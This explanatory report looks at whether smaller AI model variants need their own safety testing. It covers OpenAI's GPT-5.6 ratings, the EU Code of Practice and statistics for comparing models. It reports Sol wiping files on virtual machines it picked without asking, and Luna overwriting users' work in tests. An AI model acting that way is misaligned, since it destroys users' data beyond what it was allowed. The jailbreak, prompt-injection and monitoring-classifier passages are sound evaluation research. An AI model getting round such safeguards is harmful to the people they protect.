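In July 2026, OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. It had never before given that rating to a smaller, faster member of a model family. None of the three reached High for AI self-improvement.

In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Critical means, for example, that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI sets a warning level for each test and looks at the results together. The table gives the highest score it reports for any of the three models:

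| Test | Threshold | Warning level | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | High | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | High | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Practical know-how, 60 questions | High | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | High | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble well | Critical | 0.600 | 0.529 (Sol) |
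| Protein binding | Critical | 30% | 7.6% (Sol) |
| DNA design | Critical | 90% | 13.7% (Sol) |

The virus-shell score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, with 1 being perfect. Most of the warning levels for High are based on how well human experts did on the same questions. Scores on three of the four tests for High exceeded the warning levels, so OpenAI treated all three models as High as a precaution.

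Terra's win on practical know-how is weak evidence, as is Luna's top score on the same test in August, because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI also suspects that the test has become too easy to separate strong models. Still, the flagship's score was not an upper limit for the family on one of the four tests that OpenAI uses for this rating.

OpenAI reports only Sol's scores on the three biology tests for the Critical threshold, yet it concludes that none of the three models is Critical. The conclusion is safest for DNA design, where Sol was far below the warning level. The margin was smaller on the virus-shell test, where Sol scored 0.529 and a simple baseline program 0.288. Nothing suggests that Terra or Luna would have done better, but models don't always rank as expected on such tests. On protein binding, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.5 percent of cases and its successor, GPT-5.5,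 in 0.4 percent.

OpenAI gives more support for its decision on cybersecurity. All three models exceeded the High threshold on 63 hacking challenges, which OpenAI had chosen because an earlier model rarely solved them. Sol solved 96.7 percent. Terra did better than the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, while Luna did better than GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already rated both older models High, so a High rating for Terra and Luna follows easily. The older models set a lower limit on the new models' capability, and the inference is much safer because an error would lead to too many safeguards rather than too few.

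To rule out Critical, OpenAI relied on a test in which Sol spent days searching for flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI argues that the result also applies to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on tests such as the hacking challenges. This is a good version of the argument because it compares the models in the relevant domain, and Sol's large lead on SEC-Bench Pro supports it. Its weak point is that Sol solved nearly every hacking challenge, so those challenges can't measure Sol's full lead over Terra.

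The conclusion also applies only to one generation. Three months later, GPT-6.1 Terra did reach the Critical threshold.

Outside evaluators also concentrated on the flagship, and OpenAI gives their main results for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Irregular, a security company, had Sol look for unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges but none of the nine hardest. These tests could not have shown whether Terra or Luna was unusually strong at this kind of work.

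A developer can't treat a model's ordinary results as an upper limit for OpenAI's Pro settings, which are slower and more expensive because they use more computation on each question. OpenAI reports results for GPT-5.5 Pro on two of the biology tests. On DNA design, it scored 16.5 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for ordinary GPT-5.5 and 13.7 percent for the newer Sol. Its lead over ordinary GPT-5.5 is about 15 of 550 tasks and could be chance. On protein binding, Pro had no successes. For Sol, OpenAI used a lot of computation in its search for flaws in well-defended software, so that search should cover at least part of what a Pro setting could add.

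### Developers that tested the smaller model

Testing a variant can also show that it needs fewer safeguards than the flagship. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes tests of whether people could misuse the model to produce weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under AI Safety Level 2, a less restrictive set of safeguards than the Level 3 it used for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. If Anthropic had applied the larger models' rating, it would have restricted Haiku more than its test results justified.

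According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company assessed the model's risks in several areas even though the model doesn't advance its capability frontier. Anthropic rated the risk from the model's own misaligned behavior as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A developer that had relied on the previous Sonnet's results would have missed that increase.

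Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 combines a comparison to an earlier model with direct tests. Anthropic says Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk, and that its tests of Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties. Opus 5 could still be better at a particular dangerous task without being more capable overall, so the direct tests are an important part of the argument.

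A lighter approach is to test the variant in some domains and rely on the flagship's results in others. For its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI removed the safeguards from the fast variant and ran seven benchmarks covering biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion. Grok 4 Fast solved 30 percent of 40 hacking challenges and scored 54.5 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting. xAI concludes that the variant "approaches but remains below" Grok 4, but the card doesn't list Grok 4's scores, so readers need another document to check this. For autonomous hacking and for radiological and nuclear risks, xAI applied its Grok 4 assessments to the variant unchanged. Still, the card provides direct evidence about the variant in several dangerous domains, which Google's card for Gemini 3 Flash doesn't.

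### The European Union's conditions

The EU's Code of Practice sets out when a developer may rely on a comparison with another model. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying legal duties on August 2, 2026.

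The developer first needs a "safe reference model". Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the EU published the Code in July 2025, or the developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models.
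- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer can then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" if three further conditions hold:

- The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
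- The new model's scores on relevant, inexpensive benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, behavior, tools or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially, and there is no other good reason to expect a higher risk.

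The benchmark condition is much stricter than a claim that the variant is less capable overall. The variant has to meet it on every relevant test, and the developer has to run those tests, so an untested variant can't qualify. Taken literally, the condition would exclude almost any model as capable as its reference. For example, with ten independent benchmarks, an equally capable model would have a better than 99 percent chance of scoring higher than the reference on at least one.

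The allowance for minor increases avoids this but makes the rule vague, since the Code gives no number for "minor" or "negligible". The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information, but doesn't say how wide. For example, with Sol as the reference model, Terra would fail a strict reading of the rule for biological risk because it scored higher than Sol on practical know-how, unless OpenAI treated the difference as noise.

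The Code also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. A reference model released since July 2025 must have gone through the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it can't normally serve as the reference for the next one. Each comparison is between single versions, so a result for the July release of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't automatically cover the August one.

Differences in capability can matter even if they don't appear in ordinary benchmarks. The Code lists a model's ability to detect when it is being tested as a possible source of serious risk. To treat Gemini 3.7 Flash as similarly safe to 3.1 Pro, Google would have had to explain why Flash's better situational awareness didn't materially raise the risk of losing control of the model.

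The developer of a model that qualifies doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report or have independent evaluators test it before release. The Future of Life Institute's overview also describes an exemption from giving outside evaluators free access after release. These exemptions remove much of the outside checking that could reveal a wrong comparison. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, calls the clause on safer models "pretty broad ranging".

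Two other provisions reduce the work for developers with many models. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that a developer may write one safety report for several models if one model's assessment makes sense only alongside the others'. A developer also doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

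If a reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete all the assessments it had skipped for the variant. The Code doesn't expressly require the developer to withdraw the variant in the meantime. A new discovery about a flagship could therefore leave a variant on sale for months without a valid safety comparison or a full assessment.

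## Why a less capable variant is not always a safer one

A less capable variant can do more harm than the flagship, because safety also depends on how a model behaves and on the safeguards around it. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, overwrote users' work more often than the flagship, Sol, but was slightly better at refusing to help with violent crime.

### Skill, behavior and safeguards

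Suppose a company has a model tidy up its shared files. The model needs skill to sort them, but deleting a folder takes almost none, so a weak model can delete the wrong folder as easily as a strong model can. Whether the model checks before deleting a folder it doesn't recognize is a matter of behavior. A safeguard is something outside the model, such as software that blocks every deletion until a person approves it.

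A model's behavior comes largely from post-training, which includes examples of what to refuse, what to answer and when to ask first. A developer can use a different mix of examples for each variant. A distilled variant learns its teacher's caution only in the kinds of situations its training covers.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research which found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, more in some categories than in others. A developer who trains a variant to be better at coding could therefore unintentionally make it less careful.

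### Refusals and carefulness in GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested all three July models without outside safeguards, so the scores reflect the models' own behavior. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Extremism | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Self-harm, single answers | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
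| Self-harm, long conversations | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Avoiding overwrites | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding overwrites and completing the task | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The first four rows give the share of answers that stayed within OpenAI's rules. OpenAI based these tests on real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The violence test covers requests for help with violent acts. The gore test covers only graphic or gratuitous descriptions, so a model can fail it without helping anyone hurt someone.

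Sol did best on gore but worst on the other three. Of the eight categories that OpenAI tested this way, Terra beat Sol in seven and Luna beat Sol in six. Most of these differences are tiny. The extremism scores are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test has 53 conversations and that Sol failed one more than Terra and Luna did. The gore scores are multiples of 1/65, so Luna probably failed eight more conversations than Sol, though even that difference could be due to chance.

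The models' ranking on gore also changed within a month. For the August releases, OpenAI reports 0.765 for Sol and 0.865 for Luna. It ran the August tests at the lowest reasoning effort, so the scores aren't directly comparable with July's, but they are a good reason not to treat weakness on gore as a fixed trait of smaller models.

Luna doesn't seem to score well just by refusing everything. On harmless questions about advanced biology, Luna and Sol both avoided needless refusals 98.9 percent of the time, and Terra 97.8 percent.

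Sol, the flagship model, did worst relative to Terra and Luna in long conversations about self-harm, in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad answers. About 14 percent of Sol's messages broke the rules, compared with 5 percent of Terra's and 10 percent of Luna's.

The overwrite test measures carefulness. OpenAI gives the model a job and plants a user's changes and data where the model is working, and the model has to finish without overwriting them. Sol failed to protect them 17 percent of the time and Luna 27 percent, so Luna was about 1.6 times as likely to destroy a user's work. When the models did protect the work, Sol completed the job 53 percent of the time and Luna 44 percent.

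Carefulness depends partly on skill, because a model has to detect the user's changes and keep track of them. But the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites, better than the more capable Sol. OpenAI had kept earlier models careful by adding cautious instructions to their prompts. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train carefulness into the models instead, so they could work more independently.

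Greater skill and persistence can also make a model's behavior worse. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions and found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and wiped files on them. OpenAI suspects Sol's persistence at high reasoning effort is part of the cause. It ran these replays only on Sol, so they don't show whether Terra and Luna share the problem.

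Behavior can also improve from one generation to the next within the same tier. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), both new models did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts in OpenAI's alignment tests, including tests for misleading claims about coding work.

### Factual errors

Smaller models make more factual errors. OpenAI tested the July models on conversations in which users had reported a mistake. It counted both new errors and repeats of the reported one, and larger models tended to do better. This fits the evidence that how much a model knows depends heavily on its size.

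In the August results, the gap between Sol and Luna depends on the kind of question. Sol's error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, an older ChatGPT model, on all three sets of prompts. Luna's were lower by a similar amount on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but by only about 30 percent on the other two sets, so its error rates on those two must have been about 1.75 times Sol's.

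### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. In OpenAI's test, an attacker adapts its approach over a long conversation, and the model's score reflects how well it resists the worst attacks. OpenAI found that the July Sol, the August Sol and the August Luna were each about as resistant as their recent predecessors. It calls these results directional rather than definitive, so they can't rule out a modest difference between tiers.

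Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models don't support a simple rule that the bigger model is harder to trick with prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Terra resisted 94.6 percent of known attacks delivered through search results and other tools, Sol 91.0 percent and Luna 89.7 percent. But Luna did best against GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to invent new attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that its attacks succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. These rates may be low because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to improve the GPT-5.6 models' defenses.

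### What protects Luna

OpenAI gave Luna fewer safeguards than Sol and Terra, although it treated all three as High for hacking and biology. Sol and Terra run with activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers inside the model as it writes. If the classifiers detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ.

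Luna still has several safeguards. It has had safety training, and an updated version of an older classifier scans its conversations for biology and hacking. That classifier passes anything suspicious to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep asking for dangerous help.

Matching safeguards to each model's abilities makes sense, but it's hard to tell from OpenAI's figures whether Luna's safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases in a test set and 80.6 percent of the hacking cases, but it doesn't give separate figures for each model. Luna has fewer classifiers that can raise an alarm than Sol and Terra do, so its rate may well be lower.

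OpenAI also measured how its best automated jailbreak affected Sol's hacking performance. With blocking turned off, jailbroken Sol solved 83.0 percent of CyberGym tasks, almost as many as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10 percent at first and none after OpenAI improved them. This is good evidence about Sol, but it may not apply to Luna, which runs without one of the safeguard layers.

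When Sol's strict hacking safeguards block a request, ChatGPT and Codex let the user retry it on a less capable model. This helps legitimate users, but it is safe only if the weaker model's safeguards are good enough for what that model can do.

### Security flaws in generated code

Smaller models often write less secure code, though not always. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each model attempted each task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total. Each task involves a security risk, such as writing a stranger's text into a log, but the instructions don't mention security. One automated test checks whether the program works, and another runs it on an input designed to exploit the flaw.

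The main measure is the gap between working code and secure code:

$$\text{gap} = \text{share that works} - \text{share that works and is secure}$$

For a single attempt, this is the share of programs that work but are insecure. For several attempts, each share becomes the chance of getting at least one such program. If n of the 100 programs qualify, the chance of at least one in k attempts is

$$1-\frac{\binom{100-n}{k}}{\binom{100}{k}}$$

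Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task, and 60 work but only two of those are also secure. A user who takes one program at random has a 60 percent chance of getting one that works and a 2 percent chance of getting one that is also secure, a gap of 58 points. A user who takes fifty is certain to get a working program and has a 75 percent chance of getting a secure one, so the gap falls to 25 points. The user still has to recognize the secure program, and ordinary tests won't reveal it.

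The table shows how much wider the smaller model's gap was in the newest pairs. A negative number means that the smaller model had the narrower gap:

| Pair | One attempt (points) | Fifty attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, April | +5.9 | +4.2 (may be chance) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B and 397B | −0.4 (may be chance) | −0.5 (may be chance) |
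| Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro | −4.8 | −1.5 (may be chance) |

Across all generations, Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 such comparisons, and 13 showed no clear difference. In the other nine, the smaller model was worse eight times and better once, with Gemini 3.7 Flash. About one of 22 comparisons would show a clear difference by chance alone, so the Gemini result is weak evidence, but chance is much less likely to explain the eight results in the other direction.

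Flash had a narrower gap than Pro, but both Google models wrote code that was working and secure about 66 percent of the time. Pro's code worked more often, 94 percent of the time compared with about 89 for Flash, but the extra working programs were in effect insecure. A model can narrow its gap just by writing more programs that don't work. Flash was also six months newer than Pro.

A variant that is safer than its own flagship can still be less safe than another company's variant. Flash was safer than its flagship, yet about 23 percent of its programs worked but were insecure. The figure was about 19 percent for Luna, which did worse than its own flagship, Sol, at 13 percent.

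Upgrading a variant can also make its code less secure. The gap grew from about 12 points for GPT-5 mini, which the study treats as Luna's predecessor, to about 19 for Luna.

More capable models also introduced a new flaw. In one task, models had to write a program that searches text for a pattern supplied by a user. Older flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search, while the newest ones treated the pattern as a regular expression, which allows more powerful searches but can also let an attacker tie up the computer.

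The study covers single functions, not whole projects where another programmer might catch a flaw. Some types of flaw appear in only one or two tasks, so the overall gaps are more reliable than the results for any one type. The models might also make fewer of these errors if they were told to write secure code.

### When lower skill limits the harm

There is still a good argument that less capable variants are safer. Some serious harms require a long series of difficult steps, and a model that can't complete them can't cause the harm, however badly it behaves. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the August Luna failed three scenarios that Sol passed, including one that required the attacker to avoid detection software.

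Each model had 16 tries at each scenario, so a few extra attempts didn't make up for Luna's lower skill. But a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would fail 16 in a row about 85 percent of the time. An attacker who can make thousands of tries might succeed, provided the target doesn't notice the failures.

For simpler harms, the number of uses matters more. The expected damage is

$$\text{damage} = \text{tasks} \times \text{chance of a harmful error} \times \text{average cost of an error}$$

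At GPT-5.6's launch prices, 100 tasks on Sol cost as much as 500 on Luna, if both models use the same number of tokens per task. At the failure rates in the overwrite test, Sol would destroy someone's work 17 times in those 100 tasks, and Luna 135 times in its 500. Luna would then do less damage overall only if its average error were less than about an eighth as harmful as Sol's. Real failure rates should be far lower, because OpenAI made the test difficult, but the comparison holds if the ratio between the two models' rates is similar.

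The price difference is wider in the GPT-6 generation, where Luna costs a twentieth as much as Sol, according to Franzen. OpenAI also offers Luna to free users, many of whom probably check its work less carefully than a professional would.

A less capable model that is cheap enough for mass use is most likely to be more dangerous than a stronger one when the harmful act is easy and people rarely check the result. Lost files, false medical claims and insecure code are examples. So are crude attacks on many poorly protected computers, which OpenAI designs its safeguards to prevent. An attacker who needs only a few of ten thousand targets to be vulnerable may prefer the cheaper model.

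## How to test whether a variant is less capable

You can test whether a variant is less capable than its flagship by having both models attempt the same tasks and estimating the largest advantage the variant could plausibly have. If that advantage is too small to matter, you can treat the variant as no more capable on that kind of task. Otherwise, the test hasn't settled the question.

1. Write down the claim and the margin, which is the largest advantage for the variant that you are willing to overlook.
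2. Record exactly which versions of the models you are testing.
3. Choose tasks for each domain that matters to the decision.
4. Give both models equally good harnesses and equal elicitation.
5. Run both at several levels of reasoning effort, including the highest.
6. Repeat the runs.
7. Compare the results task by task and calculate the upper limit of the variant's advantage.
8. Do fuller testing if the limit is above the margin or if the test itself has a serious flaw.

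Much of this is standard practice in testing AI models. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, covers the choice of tasks, elicitation and record-keeping. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the statistics below mostly follow Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

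### The claim and the margin

"Luna is worse than Sol" is too vague to test. A better claim is "On fixing software bugs, with one attempt per task at the highest effort, Luna solves at most 2 percentage points more than Sol." The number of attempts belongs in the claim because it can change the gap. In Together AI's comparison, GLM-5.3's lead over its Flash variant shrank from 5.6 points with one attempt per task to 2.6 with four.

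*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that choose from a list of answers, defines a margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. It uses a margin of 2 points and recommends a smaller one where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

In safety work, the margin depends on how far below the capability threshold the flagship scored. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 60 percent and a 5-point allowance for better elicitation, a flagship that scored 45 had almost 10 points of room, and one that scored 52 had only 3.

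Buyers usually need the reverse test, which checks whether the variant is at most slightly worse. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends it when a candidate model has another advantage, such as lower cost. The calculation is the same, but with the two models swapped.

Testers should choose the margin before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who finds that the variant might be 4 points better can decide that 5 points don't matter. Even an honest choice can affect the conclusion. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on 542 tasks and reports that its conclusions would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1. That range is narrow, so a reader with a stricter standard might reach different conclusions.

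### Recording what was tested

NAAIMES recommends recording the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and every setting. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different limits on input length or different quantization.

The same model file can give different answers on different machines. Michelson and colleagues ran identical files of two small models on a Mac and on a small computer board that a drone could carry. The same model did better on both machines, but some individual answers changed. Testing on a substitute machine can therefore help a tester decide which model to try first, but it can't replace a final test on the real system.

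The tester also needs a rule for runs that fail. Michelson and colleagues kept every scheduled question in the total and counted crashes, invalid answers and overlong questions as wrong. If they had dropped the failures, crashing on hard questions could have raised a model's score.

### Equal harnesses and equal elicitation

A tester can compare two models fairly by giving both the same harness or by giving each the harness that suits it best. The same harness is right for a buyer who has already built a product and wants to know which model works better in it. When testing whether models reach a capability threshold, each should have its own best harness, because an attacker would use whatever works. NAAIMES similarly says that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, but that the scoring should always be the same.

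The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) summarizes a study of six harnesses in which the same model's success rate differed by up to 44 points. It also describes a study of 66 combinations of models and harnesses, which found that the ranking of the models can reverse from one harness to another.

Wang and Huang also ran four small models in five harnesses on 18 tasks. Their own harness, Mingbird, had the highest average with every model. They have an interest in that result, but they report that the feature they designed Mingbird around, a set of checks before the model may finish, explained little of its lead.

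Studies conflict on whether stronger or weaker models gain more from a better harness, so a tester can't run both in a poor harness and correct the measured gap afterward.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that some elicitation methods improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. AISI warns that such methods often transfer poorly between models, so a prompt that brings out the flagship's best work may not do the same for the variant. A tester should spend about the same amount of time on each model.

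The tester should use one set of tasks to choose prompts and another to measure the final scores. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks with any of ten prompts. The best of the ten runs will still score about 58 percent on average, purely by luck. The same applies to choosing the level of reasoning effort, and the best level may differ between models.

### Comparing task by task

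Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0 percent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2. The split below is invented, but it matches those totals:

| | Flagship solved it | Flagship failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant solved it | 350 | 40 | 390 |
| Variant failed | 31 | 79 | 110 |
| Total | 381 | 119 | 500 |

The 429 tasks on which the models agree don't affect the difference in scores. It comes entirely from the 71 on which they disagree. Give each task a value of 1 if only the variant solved it, −1 if only the flagship did, and 0 otherwise. With b tasks solved only by the variant, c solved only by the flagship, and n in total, the variant's average advantage is

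$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{40-31}{500} = 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. To find how much this might vary with a different set of similar tasks, start with the variance of the values, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every disagreement has a square of 1 and every agreement a square of 0, so the average square is (b + c)/n. The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by n:

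$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\hat d^{\,2}\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.142-0.0003}{500}} \approx 0.017$$

This is Miller's formula for paired differences, applied to tasks that a model either solves or fails, except that he divides by n − 1 instead of n in one place, which makes almost no difference here. The 95 percent interval is 1.8 ± 1.96 × 1.68, or about −1.5 to 5.1 points.

For a safety decision, only the upper end of the confidence interval matters. A one-sided limit at the 5 percent level uses 1.645 instead of 1.96, which gives 1.8 + 1.645 × 1.68, or about 4.6 points. The variant fails a 2-point margin because both the one-sided and two-sided upper limits exceed it.

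Comparing only the two total scores would raise the standard error from 1.7 points to 2.7, because the calculation would ignore that both models tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones.

Pairing results by task can change the conclusion, as it does for the 5.6-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Flash. Together AI reports a correlation of 0.61 between the two models' results on each task. From its published counts, the standard error of the gap is roughly 2.9 points with pairing and 4.7 without. With pairing, the upper limit for Flash's score minus GLM-5.3's is about −0.8 points, so Flash is very probably worse on tasks like these. Without pairing, the limit is about +2.1, so the same data wouldn't meet a 2-point margin.

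These formulas treat the tasks as a sample from a larger group of similar tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the larger group "generalized accuracy", to distinguish it from accuracy on one fixed benchmark. If a buyer cares only about those exact 500 tasks, the interval should be narrower, because the only uncertainty is run-to-run variation in the models' answers. Safety teams need the wider interval, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in a benchmark.

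### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A common mistake is to test whether the two scores differ, find no significant difference, and conclude that the variant is no better. In the exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split 71 disagreements at least as unevenly as 40 to 31. That probability is about 34 percent, and researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 5 percent.

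The 40-to-31 split is therefore consistent with no difference between the models, but also with a 4-point advantage for the variant. If the variant really were 4 points better, a test of this size would miss the difference about a third of the time. A smaller test would miss it more often, so accepting "no significant difference" as proof of equal capability would make a variant easier to clear with a worse test.

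The upper limit doesn't have this problem, because a smaller test gives a higher limit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting the tightest margin that the data support, which is about 4.6 points in the example. Readers can then compare it with the margin their decision requires.

A large enough test can also detect a difference too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on matching puzzles in English and Korean, with 900 pairs for each model. Four of 12 models had a statistically significant difference, but none was larger than 4.8 points, which is within the 10-point margin.

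### How many tasks a test needs

The same reasoning gives the number of tasks needed. Let m be the margin, d the variant's true advantage, and ψ the share of tasks on which the two models' results differ. The variant passes if its measured advantage plus 1.645 standard errors is below m.

The measured advantage varies around d. In 80 percent of tests, it will be less than 0.842 standard errors above d. For the variant to pass in those tests, it must still pass at that point:

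$$d + 0.842\,SE + 1.645\,SE = m$$

The standard error therefore has to be (m − d)/2.487. It is also the square root of (ψ − d²)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{2.487^2\,(\psi-d^2)}{(m-d)^2}$$

If there is no true difference between the two models, they disagree on 14 percent of tasks, and the margin is 2 points, the test needs 6.18 × 0.14 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 tasks. Miller's formula has the same form, but it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because it tests for a difference in either direction.

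The number of tasks depends heavily on the variant's true advantage:

| Variant's true advantage (points) | Tasks needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| +1 | 8,600 |
| 0 | 2,200 |
| −1 | 960 |
| −3 | 340 |
| −5 | 170 |

A little testing is therefore enough to confirm that a much worse variant is no better than its flagship. Variants that nearly match their flagships take more testing, and assumptions about them are also the most likely to be wrong.

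A tester who needs a large final test can tune prompts and settings on a few hundred tasks and keep the rest for the final comparison. NAAIMES suggests starting with 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final scores, which would require at least 7,000 tasks in total for a final test of 2,200. But it adds that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage.

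### Repeated runs

A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating the runs and averaging each model's results on each task removes some of this noise. Miller separates the variance of the difference into two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

The first term is how much the models' true difference varies from task to task. The other two are the run-to-run noise of models A and B, each divided by that model's number of runs. More runs shrink these two terms but not the first.

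In the example, the total variance with one run per task was about 0.14. If half of this is noise, running each model four times per task would reduce the variance to 0.07 + 0.07/4, or 0.0875, and the number of tasks needed would fall from 2,200 to about 1,350. Even unlimited repeats couldn't reduce that number below about 1,100. Four runs on 1,350 tasks also take about two and a half times as many attempts as one run on 2,200, so new tasks are a better use of money if the tester can get them.

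Often no more tasks are available, and then running each task several times helps a lot. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A tester who runs 113 tasks four times each has 113 independent results, not 452, because repeating a task doesn't make it a new one. Counting all 452 runs as independent would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

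Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Doing so can change the average score and make results vary more from task to task. His example is a set of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

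### Related tasks and several domains

Tasks that come in groups provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If a benchmark has five problems from each software project, a model that knows the project may solve all five. Miller's formula for this case adds up the differences within each group before squaring them:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\left(\sum_{\text{tasks in group}}(d_i-\hat d)\right)^2}$$

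Here d_i is the difference on task i. The standard error is about the same as before if the results within a group are unrelated, and larger if they tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose the 500 tasks came from 100 projects, five from each, and the differences within a project had a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would rise from 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the upper limit from 4.6 to 6.6. Miller found that, for single models' scores on real benchmarks, grouping nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test translated into several languages and roughly tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

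Testing several domains can make it harder for an equally capable variant to pass. Suppose a developer will skip fuller testing only if the variant passes in all five relevant domains. Requiring all five already protects against wrongly clearing the variant, so the limits don't need correction. But an equally capable variant with an 80 percent chance of passing in each domain has only about a 33 percent chance of passing in all five, if the results are independent. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the tester would need about 3,900 tasks per domain instead of 2,200.

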